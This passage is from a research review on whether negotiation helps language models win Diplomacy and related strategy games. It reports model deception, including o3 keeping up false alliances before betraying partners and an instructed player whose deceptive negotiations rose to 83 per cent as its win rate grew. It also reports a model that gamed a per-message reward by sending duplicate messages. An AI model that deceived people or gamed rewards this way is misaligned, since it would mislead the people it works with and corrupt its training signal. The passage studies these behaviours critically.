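None of these rankings includes Cicero or strong human players. Duffy's team left games against people to future work. Strong players told *AI Finds A Way* in August 2026 about their experiences against programs, but those programs were Diplodocus and Cicero, both from 2022. A model that beats six copies of Devstral-Small as France has shown it can exploit weak opponents from a good starting position, but against six experienced people it would also have to persuade some of them not to attack it.

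## Does talking help language models win?

A language model's score cannot show whether its messages helped, because a model that writes well probably also chooses better moves. Similarly, human players who talk more tend to gain more supply centres, but they may talk more because they are already doing well. An experiment that removes or changes one player's messages can separate cause from correlation. Researchers have run such experiments with language models, but mostly in games much simpler than Diplomacy.

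### What do successful people write?

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* compares what people wrote in 4,000 webDiplomacy games with how well they did. The researchers looked for eight tactics, and a message could contain several. They tested three small language models on 128 messages that experts had labelled. Qwen3-8B with full instructions and examples matched the experts' labels best, so the researchers used it to label the rest. It was most reliable on apologies and compliments and least reliable on personal thoughts.

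The table shows how each tactic relates to the number of centres a player gained that year. The last column comes from a regression that controls for the amount of text and the use of the other tactics.

| Tactic | What the message contains | Simple correlation | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game move | A plan or suggestion for either player's units | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Rapport | An attempt to build trust between the two players | 0.20 | 0.41 |
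| Shared information | News about a third player | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | Reasons for a past or future move | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apology | Regret about a past move | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliment | A greeting or praise | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassurance | Support for a worried recipient | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Personal thoughts | The sender's own feelings or opinions | 0.13 | −0.05 |

All eight tactics have positive simple correlations with success, largely because people who write more use more of every tactic. In the regression, four have negative coefficients, and only discussing moves and building rapport still have a clear positive link with success.

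Even these links are weak. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in centres gained. The researchers also trained programs to predict from the tactics whether a player would gain centres. The predictions were right about 61 per cent of the time, which the researchers compare with 50 per cent for guessing. But judging from the published precision and recall, a program that always predicted no gain would have been right about 54 per cent of the time.

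Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than losers with the same number of centres. With five centres, winners used them about 20 times a year and losers about 12.5 times, so winners don't talk more only because they have more units to discuss. But their position could still explain the difference. One player with five centres may be about to take Belgium with an ally and have a lot to arrange, while another is under attack from three sides and has nobody left to talk to. Skill could also explain it, since skilled players may both write more and move their units better.

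### How do models' messages differ?

The same researchers gave three language models 1,000 situations from human games and asked each to reply to the other player's last message. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to people's mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was furthest from it, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did, and sounded more certain and more formal.

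The researchers then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from turns that were followed by a gain in centres. The models' mix of tactics became more like people's, especially for the Llama model that had differed most. But a message can use the right tactics and still be useless. In one example, the trained Llama model warmly agreed to a joint plan and promised to move an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St Petersburg, though neither unit could make that move in a single turn. The researchers did not test whether the training helped the models win.

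### What changes when a model learns the game?

If messages help, a model that learns by trial and reward should start to write more useful ones. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* examines two training runs of this kind on Qwen3-235B, each with 3,200 games. The model played 16 games from each starting situation, and training made it more likely to repeat choices from the games with above-average rewards for that group.

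One run improved, but the other stopped improving early. The model in the second run never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game, so the difference between the runs had little to do with diplomacy.

The reward was 1 point for each centre gained, with a bonus of 0.2 for each centre above the starting number. The model also earned 0.02 for every message it sent before units moved, so 50 messages earned as much as the basic reward for a centre. It began to send duplicate messages and to write duplicate diary entries, although the diary entries earned nothing. So an increase in messages during this training is not evidence that talking helped the model win.

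To find changes in what the model wrote, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable themes. They ran the game records through a separate model, Gemma 3 27B, and looked for features that became more or less common during training. A language model then grouped related features into hypotheses, for example that the player issues more ultimatums later in training. The researchers got other hypotheses by having language models summarize the games and compare the summaries.

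They tested whether each hypothesis helped readers tell which of two short excerpts came from early in training and which from late. When the readers were language models, 26 of the 29 hypotheses from grouped features helped significantly, compared with 3 of the 14 from summaries.

People found the task harder. The table shows some of the results from 32 volunteers.

| What the hypothesis predicts later in training | Correct answers with the hypothesis | Change from having no hypothesis |
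|---|---|---|
| Dividing the map into "mine" and "yours" | 100% | +52 points |
| More hostility to Germany | 89% | +41 |
| Writing like an emperor, with royal titles | 83% | +35 |
| Ultimatums | 80% | +32 |
| Coalitions against a shared enemy | 75% | +27 |
| Explicit exchanges of one favour for another | 46% | −2 |
| Formal non-aggression pacts | 33% | −15 |
| More deception | 25% | −23 |
| Fewer problems submitting orders | 0% | −48 |

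The volunteers gave 277 answers about 18 hypotheses, or about 15 for each, so the individual figures are rough. Some hypotheses misled people because the excerpts did not contain the behaviour they described. Deception is especially hard to see in an excerpt of fewer than 200 words, which may include an offer of peace but not the attack that followed. The failed test therefore cannot establish whether the model became more deceptive or stayed honest.

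Three developers of the training system had earlier rated the hypotheses without knowing where they came from. They rated 90 per cent of those from summaries as helpful, although most of these did not help readers tell early play from late play.

A habit can become more common as a model improves without causing the improvement. Using imperial titles, for example, probably did not help the model capture many centres. To test whether the habits helped, the researchers gave an untrained Qwen3 model, playing France, a list of ten behaviours from the successful run, with examples. It scored 43.7 on average with the list and 38.2 without it, a gain of 14 per cent.

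The researchers report a *p*-value of 0.006 and describe ten games with the list and ten without. The published averages and spreads give that *p*-value only if there were about twenty games of each kind. With ten of each, it would be about 0.06.

The list also gave advice on moves, such as attacking Germany and taking calculated risks, and one example set out a complete opening for France. *Democratizing Diplomacy* had already found that more forceful instructions about moves could greatly improve a model's results as France. The advice on messages may therefore have contributed nothing to the gain.

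### What if one player cannot negotiate?

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of negotiation directly in a conquest game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players can see only their own territories and adjacent ones. On each turn, a player may open one private conversation of up to eight messages and may place up to two armies on another player's territory to help that player. Agreements are not binding.

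The researchers first had 40 people play 82 games, facing three language models in each game. The people won 41.5 per cent, while a mixture of six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI won 22.0 per cent from the same positions. People closed a deal in 73.5 per cent of their negotiations, compared with 94.0 per cent for the models. People also made 0.06 promises of military help per deal, compared with 0.38 for the models, but received slightly more promises of help than the models did.

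People might have won for other reasons, such as better attacks. To test whether negotiation mattered, O'Neill and colleagues had models play from 162 starting positions and changed the rules or instructions for one player at a time.

| Change to one player | Games won | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Told to keep a single partner | 16.7% | 0.10 |
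| Told to propose deals in its own favour | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Told to seek military help | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

The player that could not negotiate won little more than half as often as before. This is much better evidence that negotiating affects winning than the correlations from human games, because the starting positions were the same and the researchers chose who would be silent. Judging from the *p*-value, the drop in its win rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 percentage points. With five comparisons, some results may also be due to chance, and none would pass a strict correction requiring a *p*-value below 0.01.

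The result measures how much worse a player does when it alone cannot communicate, while the other three can still make deals, including deals against it. If none of the four could communicate, their average win rate would still be a quarter, because every game has one winner. The silent player could neither send nor receive messages, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of influencing others from that of learning their plans.

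### How often do models lie, and does it pay?

The first public games between language models produced stories about lying. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* describes OpenAI's o3 keeping up false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners. Xataka On's *A programmer had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI models play* reports that Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone, even when this guaranteed its defeat. Neither account defines a lie or reports how often the models lied.

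A chart from September 2026 reportedly shows that more skilled models lie more, except for OpenAI's. This claim can't be checked without the chart's data and its definition of a lie. It also fits poorly with accounts of o3, an OpenAI model, although newer models may behave differently.

Researchers who report deception rates count different things. O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read each negotiation, along with the private reasons of the player who started it, and check for lies, deliberately misleading statements, and important intentions hidden in bad faith. This definition is broader than Peskov's, which covers only messages the sender marked as knowingly false. O'Neill and colleagues also counted whole negotiations rather than single messages, and a negotiation contains several messages and so more chances to deceive.

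*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (2026) counts deceptive messages from GPT-5.4 agents that gather resources. The agents' instructions did not mention deception or strategy.

| Players | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| People in Peskov's Diplomacy games | Messages the sender marked as lies | 4.9% |
| Six models in *Cooperate to Compete* | Negotiations with deception | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Cooperate to Compete* | Negotiations with deception | 31.2% |
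| GPT-5.4 agents with shared goals | Deceptive messages | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.4 agents with competing goals | Deceptive messages | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 agents with a mixture of goals | Deceptive messages | 19.3% |

Readers cannot use these figures to rank model families, because the games, instructions and definitions all differ. Surprisingly, the GPT-5.4 agents deceived most often when their goals were fully aligned. Agents with competing goals also wrote less, so the gap is even larger per opportunity to write than per message. For example, an agent that wrote in all ten rounds and deceived in three would have a deception rate of 30 per cent by either measure. An agent that wrote in only four of the ten rounds and deceived in one would have a rate of 25 per cent per message but 10 per cent per round.

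Deception is also different from breaking an agreement, because a player can mislead a partner about its goal and still carry out the deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived more often than the mixture of models but kept more of its agreements, 77.7 per cent compared with 70.2. People kept 65.4 per cent.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest. Neither that paper nor *When Agents Lie*, by Shi and colleagues, studied Diplomacy. Patel's Blood on the Clocktower matches do not show how readily models choose to deceive, because the game requires one team to do so.

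The best evidence that lying can help a player win comes from the player that O'Neill and colleagues told to deceive. The share of its negotiations that involved deception rose from 21 to 83 per cent, and its win rate rose by about half. But the researchers also told it to convince others that what helped it would help them too, which may have made it more persuasive in general. The player told to demand better deals won almost as often, though only 30 per cent of its negotiations involved deception. All the opponents were language models, which accepted nearly every deal, and people may be less trusting.

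### What do messages change between two players?

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studied much simpler games. Two copies of the same small model played ten rounds, choosing A or B each time. In half of the pairs, each copy sent the other one sentence before every round. The researchers tested four models in four games, with six descriptions of each game's situation, and ran 19,200 pairs in total.

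In every game, the two players do better if both choose A than if both choose B. The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the border agreement between France and Germany, where choosing A means keeping the promise.

| Game | A player's best choice | Average payoff without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always B | 2.34 | 2.74 |
| Snowdrift | The opposite of the other player's choice | 2.25 | 2.81 |
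| Stag hunt | The same as the other player's choice | 3.38 | 4.37 |
| Harmony | Always A | 3.40 | 4.43 |

Messages also made play steadier. Players changed their choice between rounds 18.9 per cent of the time with messages, compared with 63.8 per cent without. The effect was clear in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description. In five others, all describing the players as a team or in a social setting, messages made play less steady.

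The gains from messages are less impressive than they look, because about 94 per cent of the total across the four games came from two models that played very strangely without them. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B switched between A and B on almost every round, even in Harmony, where A is always better. Qwen's average payoff in Harmony was 2.37 without messages and 4.68 with them. Gemma and Falcon, which already played Harmony sensibly, gained almost nothing from messages there.

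Some of the steadying effect did not require a meaningful message. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded decisions with the latest message changed or removed, and calculated how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered this likelihood by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Unrelated text, which included the sentence "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4 points, but the same text raised it by 8.2 points when it appeared to come from the partner. For Falcon, unrelated text lowered the likelihood about as much as a real message did. Messages can therefore change a model's play partly by breaking up a repetitive prompt, not only by conveying the partner's intentions.

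### Why might Diplomacy be different?

Both players can gain from talking in the two-player games, but in Diplomacy two allies can gain only if someone else loses, and the others can talk too. A two-player game also cannot show the value of a plan hidden from a third player, such as a joint attack on Denmark.

*Cooperate to Compete* has rivals and private alliances, but O'Neill and colleagues made planning easier so that negotiation would matter more. They say that Diplomacy's complexity makes strategic planning more important than coordination. Players also give up less to help each other in *Cooperate to Compete*. A player cannot use its two support armies on its own territory, so it loses nothing directly by giving them away. In Diplomacy, a unit that supports an ally gives up its own move.

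Other differences could make talk more valuable in Diplomacy. In *Cooperate to Compete*, players take turns, so one can often see whether a partner has kept a promise before acting on it. In Diplomacy, everyone moves at once, so allies must agree on a target beforehand. A Diplomacy player can also talk to all six others each turn, whereas a player in the conquest game can start only one conversation. The two experiments therefore do not show whether silence would hurt a language model more in Diplomacy or in the conquest game.

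There is little evidence from Diplomacy itself. USC Viterbi reports that Cicero's score did not change significantly when researchers limited its messages or prevented it from sending any. This seems to refer to Wongkamjan's games between copies of Cicero, which are a poor guide to games against other players. In the silent games that o3 and Kimi-K2 played against weaker opponents, no player could send messages, so the results did not show how much worse a model does when only its rivals can talk.

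Researchers could use the same harness to silence one of seven equally strong models and let the other six negotiate. If every game had a winner and silence halved the model's win rate, from 14.3 to 7.1 per cent, they would need about 290 games with the silent player and 290 without for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Replaying single turns with Critical State Analysis would take less computation, but would miss alliances that take several game years to produce gains.
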